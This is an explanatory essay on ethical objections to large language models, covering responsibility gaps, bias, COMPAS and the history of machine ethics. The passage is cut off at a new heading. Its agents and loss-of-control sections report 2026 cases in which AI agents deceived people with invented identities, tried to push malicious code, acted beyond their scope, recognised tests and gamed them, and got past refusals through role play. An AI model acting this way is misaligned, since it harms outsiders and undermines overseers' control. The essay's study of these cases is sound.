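# Ethical objections to large language models and the evidence for each

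## What the objections are and what would support them

A large language model (LLM) is a computer program that developers train on very large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, then train further to answer requests. LLMs power chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, and a growing range of software that carries out tasks with little supervision. More than a billion people use conversational AI every week, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026).

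Critics raise many moral objections to LLMs. They say that nobody is accountable for what the models write, that the models help criminals and weaken users' abilities, and that companies built them on other people's work without permission. Well-designed experiments could partly settle some of these objections but not others.

### How a large language model works

Training starts with text from books, websites, computer code and forum posts. Developers cut it into short pieces called tokens and have the model predict each token from the ones before it. The model does this by giving every possible token a probability. After each prediction, an algorithm slightly adjusts the billions of numbers inside the model so that the token that really came next would have had a higher probability. After trillions of predictions, the model can continue almost any text fluently.

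Language models achieve fluency more easily than accuracy. The United Nations panel explains that a model learns to turn one sentence into many related ones, which lets it write new text but does not guarantee that the text is accurate. A false statement that a model presents as fact is called a hallucination. The same training can also enable a model to reproduce passages of its training text, which researchers call memorisation.

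A second stage, post-training, turns this text-continuing model into an assistant. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers, and developers adjust the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. Stahl and Eke (2023) note in *The ethics of ChatGPT* that OpenAI trained ChatGPT with this kind of human feedback. Developers also use this stage to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. A known risk of training on people's preferences is that raters may prefer a pleasing answer to a better one, which can teach the model sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

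A chatbot's model receives the user's message, the earlier conversation and some standing instructions from the company. It generates its reply one token at a time, usually with some randomness, so the same question can get different answers. No employee reads the reply before the user does. An agent is an LLM with tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs code. The model generates an action, receives the result as more text and generates the next action, sometimes for hours.

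### The parts of an objection

An ethical objection has a moral premise about what is wrong or what someone owes, a factual premise about what models do or cause, and a conclusion that needs both. Take the complaint that chatbots make students worse at thinking, and that it is wrong to do that to them. Written out, it runs:

1. Students who do their coursework with chatbots become worse at thinking than they would otherwise have been.
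2. It is wrong to make students worse at thinking.
3. So it is wrong to give students chatbots for their coursework.

This objection combines a factual claim, that using chatbots leaves students less able to work without them, with a moral claim, that causing this loss is wrong. Data can refute only the factual claim. A school could let a randomly chosen half of its classes use a chatbot for a term, then examine every class without one. If the chatbot classes did as well as the rest, the objection would lose its factual support, though the moral claim would stand. If they did worse, a defender of chatbots could accept the results and still argue that the students weren't wronged, perhaps because they chose the tool freely or because few people will need the ability they lost, as many now think of long division.

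Testing even the factual claim involves choices. Researchers have to turn "worse at thinking" into something an examiner can mark, and an essay, a logic puzzle and a memory test may give different results. They also have to choose what to compare. A test of existing skills before and after the term could show deskilling, where students lose an ability they had, but could miss students who never acquire the ability.

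The importance of the effect's size depends on the moral theory behind the second line. Stahl and Eke describe the standard options: consequentialism judges an act by its outcomes, deontology by the duty or intention behind it, and virtue ethics by the character of the person acting. A consequentialist has to weigh a small drop in marks against the hours that students save, and so needs the figures. *Against Vibes Part 2* (Bowman 2026), an essay by a computer scientist, rejects that kind of weighing and holds that harm always outweighs pleasure, so a foreseeable harm rules out an act whenever a harmless alternative exists.

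Bowman also has a good way of finding out what an objection rests on. When people complain that models use too much electricity, Bowman asks whether more efficient models would be ethical. If they say yes, engineers could remove the objection; otherwise, they are objecting to something else and ought to name it. Bowman considers five arguments, about resources, copyright, poor-quality output ("slop"), jobs and corporate power, and accepts only the last. Bowman concludes from it that people should avoid giving the AI industry power, but not that they must avoid every use of a model. Allowing some use depends on the factual claim that investors and lenders sustain the industry and subscribers hardly matter, which becomes weaker as the companies' revenue grows.

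It is often unclear what a critic of AI is objecting to. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, point out that "AI" can mean a computing method, a single model, an application, a network of data centres or a machine that does not exist. Posters at protests show killer robots, surveillance cameras and statistics on the water that chatbots use. Evidence about one of these may not apply to another. Luccioni and LaCroix also argue that public alarm has become a moral panic, meaning outrage far out of proportion to the objective harm, and that AI companies feed it because fear works as advertising for their products. They may be right about the companies, but an objection that benefits a company can still be true, and each objection needs to be checked separately.

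### Catalogues of the objections

Researchers were listing objections before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. In 2021 Emily Bender and colleagues called LLMs "stochastic parrots", programs that reproduce the statistical patterns of language without understanding it. The phrase has lasted: *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) uses it in arguing that people now take advice from systems with no capacity for honesty or responsibility. Laura Weidinger and colleagues followed in 2021–22 with 21 risks in six groups:

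- discrimination, hate speech and exclusion
- information hazards, such as leaks of private data
- misinformation
- malicious use
- harms that arise from the way people interact with the system
- environmental and socioeconomic harms

Weidinger's group also distinguished observed harms from anticipated ones, a difference that is easy to miss when both appear in the same list.

Larger surveys came after ChatGPT's release. Stahl and Eke checked ChatGPT against 93 partly overlapping issues from earlier work on new technologies. In *Ethical Issues in Large Language Models*, Laakso, Kemell and Nurminen searched three databases in June 2023 and narrowed 1,647 results to 116 peer-reviewed papers. They found 434 mentions of ethical issues in those papers and sorted them into 39 categories. In *Mapping the Ethics of Generative AI*, Hagendorff (2024) covered image generators as well as LLMs and included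 papers that were not peer-reviewed. He found 378 distinct issues in 179 documents and grouped them into 19 topics.

The two totals measure different things, since Laakso and colleagues counted an issue again each time another paper raised it. Both surveys found bias to be the most discussed subject, but how often a worry is discussed is weak evidence of how serious or well supported it is. Only three papers in Laakso and colleagues' survey discussed unclear accountability, and Hagendorff put accountability under "miscellaneous" because authors were so vague about it. Philosophers, by contrast, have long debated the responsibility gap, where it seems someone should answer for a harm but nobody meets the usual conditions for blame.

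By 2026 many of the old complaints remained, with some changes of emphasis. Participants in *Okay, I've Actually Softened My Take on This* (2026), a study of people on decentralised social media, objected to environmental harm, to training on others' work without permission and to the concentration of power in a few companies. These objections did not always determine what they found acceptable; one participant took the environmental worry seriously but did not put it first. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, object that developers optimise models for the user's immediate approval even as people increasingly turn to them about hard decisions and personal relationships. They explicitly base this on the premise that good mentors and therapists earn trust by being willing to say unwelcome things. The United Nations panel lists sexual abuse imagery, AI-assisted cyberattacks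 and severe mental health incidents, including deaths, that it links to sycophantic replies.

Hagendorff's survey is also an attack on the literature it covers. Many authors, Hagendorff argues, repeat one another's claims until a risk looks established, although few of them have checked the evidence. The paper gives three main examples:

- **Pathogens.** Many papers warned that LLMs could help people create dangerous germs. Hagendorff traced the citations back to a handful of experiments, none of which could show that a model helped more than a search engine.
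- **Personal data.** Authors often repeated that LLMs leak private information. Hagendorff cited a 2022 study in which models were poor at connecting such information to the right person, and argued that without this link there is no actual privacy violation.
- **Carbon emissions.** Papers stressed the emissions from training and running models. Hagendorff cited a 2023 comparison in which a model emitted less than a person doing the same task.

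These examples differ in strength. The first is a fair complaint about missing evidence, but the risk could still be real. The second depends on a definition of privacy that many people would reject. The third considers emissions per task instead of total emissions, but a person whose work a machine takes over still emits carbon. Researchers have since tested all three claims.

Hagendorff did not count how many of the 179 documents lacked evidence, so the general charge is supported only by examples. Laakso and colleagues found that three of the 21 papers that raised concerns about lost learning or easier cheating were empirical. The imbalance has persisted in at least one area, moral deskilling, which is the idea that people who defer to machines lose practice in moral judgement. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) found mostly conceptual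 and narrative work on this topic.

The main objections, with their premises separated, are these:

| Objection | Moral premise | Factual premise | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody answers for what models write | Someone should answer for a serious harm | No person meets the usual conditions for blame | Argument, court records |
| Some uses are wrong even if they hurt nobody | People owe each other honesty and respect whatever the outcome | The use involves pretence or disrespect | Argument |
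| Output is biased and false | People deserve fair treatment and the truth | Models treat groups unequally and state falsehoods | Model tests |
| Companies took writing and private data | Such use requires permission | Models learned from this material and can reproduce it | Model tests, court records |
| Users lose skill and independent thought | It is wrong to erode abilities people need | Use lowers later performance without the model | Randomised trials |
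| Models flatter, persuade and make people more alike | Influence should respect a person's own judgement | Conversations shift beliefs, choices and writing | Randomised trials |
| Models help wrongdoers | Nobody should equip others to do serious harm | Models add to what other tools already offer | Randomised trials, records of misuse |
| Models waste resources and harm workers | Costs should not fall on people who gain little | Energy use, water use, poor working conditions or job losses are large | Measurement |
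| Some users become attached, deluded or suicidal | Companies owe care to vulnerable users | Conversations cause or worsen the condition | Case reports, usage records |

### What each kind of evidence can establish

Philosophical argument can show whether a conclusion follows from its premises, and it can use imagined cases to show that a principle is too broad. It is the only method here that addresses moral premises directly, but it cannot establish how often anything happens.

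Tests of models give a model a fixed set of questions or tasks and score the results. They are easy to repeat, and they show how a particular version responded to particular inputs. Luccioni and LaCroix warn against inferring a general ability from performance on such tasks. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research with contributions from over 100 experts, reports that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. This makes good results harder to trust, though a bad result still shows that a model can misbehave. The tests also don't measure how the output affects people who read it.

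The randomised trial is the strongest design for measuring effects on people. It assigns participants to conditions by chance, which makes the groups alike on average, so researchers can attribute a difference in outcome to the condition, within a margin of error. An uplift trial uses this design to measure how much more likely people are to succeed at a task with a model than with the other tools available. The result may not hold for other people, models or periods. An average can also hide serious harm to a few participants, and no ethics board would let researchers try to induce a delusion or a suicide.

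Trials also take time, and companies may replace the model before the results appear. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench ineffective measures if they act early, or leave people exposed if they wait. How much proof to require before acting is partly a moral question.

Researchers can measure how much electricity a data centre uses or how much a company pays its data workers if they have access to the data, but often nobody outside the company does. *The Landscape of Generative AI in Information Systems* (2026) repeats an earlier finding that many environmental factors in operating widely used LLMs are unknown. Analysts must also decide what to count, because the figure for one question can be tiny while the total for the industry is large.

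Usage records, such as conversation logs, can show what millions of people do outside the laboratory, but they rarely show cause. If heavy users are lonelier than light users, for example, the chatbot may have made them lonely, or lonely people may have sought it out. Companies also hold most of the logs and decide what to release. Records of misuse are incomplete too. Bengio and colleagues find that scams, blackmail and fake intimate images are well documented, but that systematic data on how common and severe they are remain limited.

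A case report describes what happened to one person or a few. It can establish that something occurred and suggest how, often before any other evidence exists, but it cannot show how common the harm is. Among a billion weekly users, a harm that affected one in a million would produce a thousand cases, enough for years of news coverage. Many of those users will also fall ill or die for reasons unrelated to chatbots, so a death after a long conversation does not by itself show that the conversation contributed.

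Court records can contain internal documents and sworn testimony that researchers could not otherwise obtain, and a judgment determines who is legally responsible for what. How much the records prove depends on the stage of the case. A complaint contains only one side's allegations, and a settlement usually leaves them undecided. Even a final judgment applies the law of one place to the evidence that the parties chose to present, and a company can win in court and still have acted wrongly.

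## How these objections differ from earlier machine ethics

The journalist Mitchell Waldrop introduced the term "machine ethics" in a 1987 magazine article, where he argued that intelligent machines would embody values whether or not their programmers meant them to. For about thirty years, philosophers and engineers in the field mostly asked how a machine should act and who should be held responsible when it acted badly. Many objections to LLMs concern other issues, such as what people come to believe from a model's output and whose writing was used to train it. LLM agents, which can take actions, have since revived the older question of how a machine should act.

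### Rules for machines that act

In *The Nature, Importance, and Difficulty of Machine Ethics* (2006), the philosopher James Moor sorted machines by how ethics enters into their working:

- An ethical-impact agent is any machine whose use has moral consequences. Moor's example was the robot jockeys that replaced enslaved boys in camel races in Qatar.
- An implicit ethical agent has safety or honesty built into its design, as a cash machine pays out the right amount without representing any moral idea.
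- An explicit ethical agent represents moral considerations and works out from them what to do.
- A full ethical agent would also have consciousness and free will, as an adult human does.

Moor thought researchers could make progress on explicit ethical agents without settling whether a machine could ever be a full one.

Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, tried to build an explicit ethical agent. Their article *Machine Ethics* (2007) describes a program for a single medical dilemma, in which a patient refuses treatment and a health worker must accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. The program scored each option by how far it satisfied or violated three duties: to respect the patient's autonomy, to do good and to avoid harm. It derived a rule from four cases that ethicists had settled, which was that the worker should try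 again if the patient's decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would cause any harm or a serious loss of benefit. The rule gave the same answer as the ethicists in the 14 remaining cases.

In *Moral Machines* (2009), Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen doubted that rules alone would be enough. They contrasted top-down designs, where programmers supply a moral theory, with bottom-up designs, where the machine learns from examples as a child might. They favoured a mixture because rules conflict or fail to cover a case, and learned habits are hard to inspect. LLM developers ended up doing something similar when they trained models on people's preferences and also gave them written instructions.

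The field's best-known puzzles were about driverless cars, such as whether a car whose brakes fail should hit ten pedestrians or swerve and kill its passenger. Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan surveyed Americans for *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), and 76% thought it more moral to sacrifice the passenger. Participants still preferred to buy a car that would protect them.

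Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that using autonomous weapons is wrong because no one can be held responsible for the deaths they cause. He held that a war can be just only if someone can answer for the deaths in it. When an autonomous weapon kills civilians, he argued, the programmer did not choose the target, the commander could not predict the choice, and punishing the machine would be meaningless. Andreas Matthias had already named the general problem the "responsibility gap" in 2004.

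### The dispute over COMPAS

A separate debate concerned software that scores people. Courts in several US states used COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In *Machine Bias* (2016), journalists at ProPublica compared the program's scores for more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with whether they reoffended over the next two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 44.9% of Black defendants had received a medium or high risk score, compared with 23.5% of white defendants.

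Northpointe, the company that sold COMPAS, replied that its scores were fair because they meant the same thing for everyone: Black and white defendants with the same score went on to reoffend at similar rates. Both sides had their figures right. Alexandra Chouldechova, in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017), showed why with a short formula:

false-positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × d

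Suppose a program predicts who will reoffend in two groups. In each group, 70% of the people it flags reoffend, and it flags 70% of those who reoffend. If half of the first group reoffends but only a fifth of the second, the program wrongly flags 30% of the non-reoffenders in the first group and 7.5% in the second. No program can equalise all three measures unless the groups reoffend at equal rates or the predictions are perfect. Which error to equalise is a moral question that no one can answer from the data. Recorded reoffending also depends on whom the police arrest.

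### What changed with language models

A chatbot produces language, whereas a driverless car produces movements and COMPAS produces a number for a judge to weigh. Language does harm mainly through what readers believe or do afterwards. Laakso and colleagues mention advice to eat a Carolina Reaper, an extremely hot chilli, which sounds less alarming than advice to drink poison but can still hurt someone. People can therefore hold software to standards that used to apply to speakers, such as truthfulness and sincerity. For example, they can object that a chatbot is pretending when it writes "I'm sorry to hear that", an objection that wouldn't apply to a braking system.

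LLMs also have no fixed task for a regulator to certify. Stahl (2025) points out in *Locating the Ethics of ChatGPT* that earlier chatbots usually had a specific purpose, and gives the example of Microsoft's Clippy, which only helped with Office programs. COMPAS made one kind of prediction, so ProPublica could check it against later arrests. But the same LLM may draft a eulogy, explain a blood test and repair a payroll program within an hour. Nobody can list every case a chatbot might face, as the Andersons could for their program.

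Users can change an LLM's output by rewording a request, whereas a defendant could not talk COMPAS into a lower score. Some users get past refusals by presenting a dangerous request as role play. Laakso and colleagues ask whether responsibility should pass to users who deliberately bypass a developer's safeguards. Stahl argues that the moral problem lies in "affordances", the actions that a tool makes possible for a particular user in a particular setting, rather than in the user's intentions or the software alone. For example, students can use an essay generator to cheat, while in an office the same tool is a convenience.

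Earlier writers on responsibility dealt almost entirely with blame, and hardly anyone had reason to ask who deserved praise for an accurate bail score. An LLM's good outputs, however, raise questions of credit. Some researchers have listed an LLM as a co-author of their papers. The literature that Laakso and colleagues reviewed opposes this, on the ground that a model cannot answer for its mistakes. One suggestion was to instead credit the developers, the owner or the people whose data trained the model.

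Laakso and colleagues note that organisations operated most earlier AI systems, while private individuals received recommendations or supplied data. The defendants in Broward County neither chose nor operated COMPAS, whereas a defendant today can ask a chatbot whether to accept a plea offer. Direct use gives ordinary people some control but also exposes them to harms that require a willing user, such as dependence and flattery. Consent is a better defence here than it was for COMPAS, but it does not cover third parties, such as someone whose photograph a user turns into a fake intimate image.

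Finally, much of the material used to train LLMs came from the public. The Andersons needed four worked cases from ethicists, and COMPAS drew on questionnaires and criminal records. LLM developers collected books, websites and forum posts, so a novelist who has never used a chatbot may still object to how one was trained. Laakso and colleagues note that some private data reached the open internet through security breaches, so its presence there does not show that anyone agreed to its use.

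### How new the objections are

Laakso and colleagues conclude that LLMs raise few new issues of principle. Job losses through automation, for example, have worried people for centuries. The researchers fitted all 39 of their categories into the seven requirements of the European Union's *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), which include transparency, privacy and accountability. They acknowledge, however, that LLMs bring new practical difficulties, such as trade-offs between accuracy and privacy.

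The fit is weaker evidence than it looks because one author did the sorting and the search terms came from the same guidelines. The requirements are also broad enough to cover almost anything. That author put copyright infringement under transparency and fake news under human agency and oversight, where few readers would look for them.

Hagendorff reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Reviews of earlier AI guidelines had repeatedly found the same principles, including fairness, safety, privacy and accountability. In the newer literature he found topics missing from those reviews, such as hallucination, copyright, harm to human creativity and "jailbreaking", the practice of getting round a model's refusals. Fairness and safety had become more prominent, while accountability had "lost importance". But this compares academic papers with official guidelines, which naturally assign duties. It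 shows a change in what authors write about, and accountability may matter as much as before.

*Understanding the Ethics of Generative AI*, another scoping review, takes the middle position that established principles still apply but may shift in meaning and prominence. It proposes six principles for generative AI, including truthfulness, respect for intellectual property, and robustness, though robustness was already in the European guidelines.

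A more useful test of novelty is whether the old remedy still works. An auditor can compare COMPAS's error rates across groups because records show whether each defendant was rearrested. If a model writes a story about a nurse and makes her a woman, no later event can show whether that choice was correct, so measuring bias in LLMs takes different methods. Similarly, a company can delete someone's row from a database, but it can't easily remove a passage that a model has memorised, because the passage is stored across billions of parameters. The principles of fairness and privacy still hold, but engineers and regulators need new methods for applying them.

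### Agents and the older question

Neither survey contained much about AI that acts on its own. Laakso and colleagues found three papers on "self-acting AI". Hagendorff noted that authors rarely considered agents, and he dismissed worries about deceptive or power-seeking AI as speculation about "fictitious threats". By 2026 there was direct evidence on some of these worries.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave seven of them a difficult cybersecurity exercise in July 2026. Each worked as an agent on a simulated network, trying to find a protected piece of data. AISI had left internet access on and switched off the developers' filters against hacking to see how much the models could do. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos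 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press the volunteer in charge to accept it. A human reviewer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm. Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone or forbidden it to. In some runs, a faulty prompt also implied that the exercise had no legitimate solution. AISI thinks this contributed but is not the full explanation, because agents behaved similarly in some runs with correct instructions.

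Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of its 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. The company called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). Anthropic has an interest in how the incident is presented, but AISI published a separate investigation the same day.

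*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined whether the model had mistaken a real person for part of the exercise. An agent on a long task works from a running summary of what it has done. The researchers edited that summary to add evidence that the volunteer was real and had nothing to do with the test, then let the model continue in a simulation that could hurt nobody. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. With 16 edits, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 runs.

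When Moor and the Andersons began work on machine ethics, they assumed that a machine able to derive the right moral judgement would act on it. Mythos 5 could produce the right judgement and still act against it. Järviniemi and colleagues describe a form of "motivated reasoning" in which the model often argued that its target was simulated. All the clearly invalid arguments they found supported that conclusion. They suspect the cause is training that favours finishing the task, though they call their evidence for this indirect.

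In a second experiment, the same researchers ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 attempted to deliver harmful code to an outsider in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, while none of the other six exceeded 8%. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that Astra took such actions more often than two earlier OpenAI models. However, in 89% of runs Astra wrote in its reasoning that the results it was seeing were fabricated, so it may behave differently on real systems.

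Smaller cases have occurred outside tests. Anthropic (2026) describes an agent that published a personal attack on a programmer who had rejected its code. Media reports described another agent, in Australia, that hacked a gym's booking system to get its user into a class, removing someone else's reservation. In Inside AI Policy's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier called this "genie-like behavior", in which a wish comes true in an unexpected way.

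### The objection about losing control

Some critics argue that if developers cannot keep today's agents within limits, building much more capable ones risks leaving people unable to correct or stop them, perhaps permanently. They hold that companies have no right to impose this risk on people who have not agreed to it.

A strict ban on imposing risks without consent would forbid too much, including driving, which exposes pedestrians to a small chance of death without asking them. Someone who accepts driving but objects to advanced AI has to point to a difference. One difference is that most people who bear the risks of traffic also benefit from it. Another is that a country can lower its speed limits after a bad year, whereas a permanent loss of control over AI could not be corrected. A third is scale, since a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone alive has an expected toll of about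 eight million deaths. A consequentialist would weigh that toll against the lives that faster medical research might save, while a deontologist may hold that no benefit entitles a company to risk the lives of people who have not agreed.

Elected governments might consent to this risk on behalf of their own citizens, as they do when they license nuclear power stations, but they cannot consent for people in other countries, who are also exposed to it. Each developer can also argue that a rival would build the same system anyway. If that is true, one company's restraint would do less good, but that does not make the risk acceptable.

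Incidents show that agents sometimes exceed their limits, but not how often, because the rate depends on which runs are counted. Mythos 5 did so in about a fifth of its runs in AISI's test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a search of roughly 481 million transcripts that found only four incidents in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to outside systems, and no others as severe. All four came from security exercises that a faulty set-up had connected to the internet. The search concentrated on transcripts with signs of internet access, since an agent without a connection cannot attack outside systems. The total of 481 million is therefore little help in estimating what connected agents would do.

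None of these agents took control of anything. Each was pursuing an assigned task, and one reviewer stopped the worst attempt by taking ordinary care. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that the expected harm from known faults is low, but it concedes that relevant capabilities might change suddenly as models grow.

Newer models did better in the simulations. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 never attempted delivery, and Mythos 5.1 did so in 0.3% of runs. But these models were also much more likely to recognise that their conduct was being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or this awareness explains the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently attribute it to training.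 cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) notes that awareness of being tested influenced Mythos 5.2's choices in 43% of the company's audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. The company gave little indication of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

Forecasts make claims that go beyond what incidents and tests have shown. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, has long warned that AI systems could take control away from people. One danger he describes is that training rewards what people can measure, so models may learn to score well without doing what people want. This fits what Järviniemi and colleagues suspect about Mythos 5, which gives his mechanism some support. Any estimate of how likely a takeover is still rests on judgement, because there are no past takeovers from which to calculate a rate.

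The incidents and tests are good evidence that developers cannot yet guarantee that a capable agent will stay within its limits, but they do not show that a takeover is likely. Whether the objection succeeds therefore depends heavily on how large a chance of catastrophe a company may impose on everyone else, and people who agree about the experiments can still disagree about that.

Better containment would answer part of the objection. AISI is tightening its control of internet access and adding monitoring that can block an agent during a run, and it says containment should not depend on the model's restraint. This could satisfy a critic who objects only to careless testing, but not one who shares Christiano's worry, because containment leaves the training unchanged. Customers also want agents that can send messages, change files and buy things, which requires letting them act outside a contained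 environment.

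## Philosophical argument: who is responsible for what a model writes

Mythos 5 invented identities without being told to, and no one at a company chooses the words of an ordinary chatbot's reply. Some philosophers conclude that when such a reply hurts someone, there may be no one who deserves the blame. Their argument, which is older than LLMs, depends on what blame requires.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

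*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) begins with how people ordinarily assign responsibility for machines. If someone uses a candle properly and burns the house down, the user is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects candles to explode. For more complicated machines, an operating manual sets the expectations by listing what the machine will do, so the person who switches it on can control the result and accepts responsibility for it.

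Machines that learn upset this arrangement. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and had enough control to act differently.
2. A learning machine's behaviour comes from its training and its surroundings, so its makers cannot predict it in detail.
3. Its operators often cannot supervise it either, because it works too fast or because they use it where no expert is available.
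4. So for a growing class of harms, nobody meets the conditions in step 1.
5. Society will not give these machines up, so it must either blame people unjustly or find another way to deal with harms that nobody answers for.

In one of Matthias's examples, an office lift that learns the building's traffic by trial and error leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The lift has no defect, since a machine that learns this way has to make errors. Another example is a program that looks for lung cancer in microscope images, for use where there is no senior pathologist. Its programmers made it lean towards false alarms, which are less dangerous than missed cancers but still distress healthy patients. Requiring a specialist to check every result would defeat the program's purpose.

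A responsibility gap requires more than a harm for which nobody is to blame. Matthias also describes a remote-controlled vehicle that falls into a hole during a sandstorm on Mars. Nobody is to blame, and society bears the loss. Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility gaps*, defines a gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility the leading theories assign to people and how much we strongly intuit that someone should bear. The argument therefore also needs the moral premise that someone ought to answer for this harm. Matthias mostly takes this premise for granted, and several critics attack it.

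### A wrong answer about ibuprofen

Suppose a pharmacy chain puts a chatbot on its website and pays an LLM developer for the model behind it. A customer who takes warfarin, a drug that slows blood clotting, asks whether ibuprofen is safe for a sore knee. The chatbot's answer is yes. Taken together, the two drugs can cause serious bleeding, and a week later the customer is in hospital.

The developer did not write that answer and could not have found it by inspecting the model's billions of parameters. But unlike the maker of Matthias's lift, it could test the same model that customers would use, because developers usually fix a model's parameters before release and a chatbot adapts to a user mainly through notes on earlier conversations. The developer also knew that the model would sometimes give false answers. Matthias seems too quick to dismiss this kind of statistical knowledge on the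 grounds that it "is not a guarantee against errors". We blame someone who drives with worn brakes and hits a pedestrian because they could foresee that kind of accident, even though they could not know whom they would hit. A developer that knew its model was poor on drug interactions and sold it to pharmacies without a warning would be at fault in the same way. Matthias similarly says that a manufacturer might be responsible for failing to advertise a lift's dangers.

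The pharmacy had more control over this use. It decided to let a chatbot answer questions about medicines, and it could have referred questions about drug combinations to a pharmacist. A charity running the same chatbot for villages without a pharmacist would have a better excuse, because its users might otherwise get no advice.

The customer knew the least, which is why she asked. The website may have carried a notice that answers can be wrong, but unlike an operating manual, which explains what a machine will do, the notice would have given her no way to tell this answer from a correct one. In *The Ethics of Prompt Engineering*, Germani and Spitale (2026) expect more of users, such as requesting primary sources and checking them. They concede that people who know little about these systems may be unable to tell whether such precautions have worked. They divide responsibility among developers,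 institutions, users and societies according to what each can influence. The customer would bear more responsibility if she had asked the chatbot to argue that ibuprofen was safe.

That leaves the model, which produced the words. Whether it can bear responsibility is discussed below. If it can't, in most realistic versions of the case there is still a company that was careless and deserves blame. Nobody is responsible only when the developer tested the model and warned its customers, the pharmacy set sensible limits, the customer asked a clear question, and the model still gave the wrong answer. With so many people using chatbots, that will sometimes happen.

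### Whether the gap is real

Daniel Tigard, and separately Sebastian Köhler and co-authors, doubt that such cases are responsibility gaps. As Löhr explains in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* (2025), they think the standard examples are better described as accidents. Anyone who could have prevented the harm with reasonable care is to blame for it, and if nobody could have, it was bad luck. Few people see a responsibility gap when a well-tested drug turns out to have a rare side effect.

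The ibuprofen case is only partly like a rare side effect, because pharmacists know about this interaction and one who forgot it would be negligent. The critics can answer that the pharmacy is to blame for giving a pharmacist's job to a system that could not do it to a pharmacist's standard.

But suppose the chatbot makes fewer errors than pharmacists do. Using it is then easy to defend, and customers suffer less harm overall. Yet when it makes a mistake for which a pharmacist would have been to blame, perhaps nobody is to blame. This is the clearest example of a responsibility gap, and many customers would gladly accept it. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that autonomous systems need not create a gap and that a gap is not necessarily a problem. The safer chatbot supports the second claim better than the first.

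Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that there is too much responsibility, in the sense that many people owe an explanation even if none of them deserves blame. Kiener holds that people are answerable for a harm if they helped to cause it and had a duty to guard against that kind of harm, even if they did nothing wrong. One example, borrowed from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who kills a child through sheer bad luck. We would not blame the driver, but we would be appalled if he told the parents that it had nothing to do with him.

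To explain why, Kiener uses an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. Someone who fails to do what they had reason to do still has a reason to do the next best thing. A parent who cannot take the children to the beach today should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise. Similarly, a driver has a duty to guard against hitting people, so one who hits someone despite taking care should explain what happened and acknowledge his part in it.

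By this standard, the hospitalised customer could demand an account from the engineers who trained the model, the testers who approved it and the managers who put it on the website. Kiener rejects the idea that each person's responsibility shrinks as more people share it. A small contribution can weaken someone's duty to answer but does not remove it. In practice, though, the customer cannot question hundreds of people, and choosing one would be arbitrary. Kiener suggests that someone in a suitable position could volunteer to answer. Here, that might be the pharmacy's head of patient safety.

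This account explains well what the customer is owed when everyone took care, but it may not satisfy a critic who wants somebody punished. Kiener replies that once people reliably answer for harms, further blame is needed only where their answers reveal fault. This reply depends on candid answers, but a company that fears a lawsuit has a motive to say as little as possible.

In *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, Gogoshin (2024) questions whether blame is worth protecting. Many philosophers doubt that anyone deserves blame just for having done wrong, whether or not the blame does any good. Gogoshin adds that blame does harm, and that people value it mostly because it discourages wrongdoing, teaches people to notice moral reasons and lets victims protest. If other practices can do the same, nothing important is lost when AI undermines blame.

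The customer needs compensation, a corrected chatbot and an acknowledgement of what happened. She can have all three even if nobody deserves to suffer for her injury. John Danaher has warned that people expect the law to satisfy their wish for retribution, and may lose trust in it when there is nobody to punish. Gogoshin thinks we should resist that wish, but agrees that malicious wrongdoers cannot simply "get away with it". Critics of AI companies who accept that nobody deserves blame must also accept that a developer that hid its model's faults doesn't deserve it, although a regulator could still fine the company to deter others.

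### Credit for good output, blame for bad

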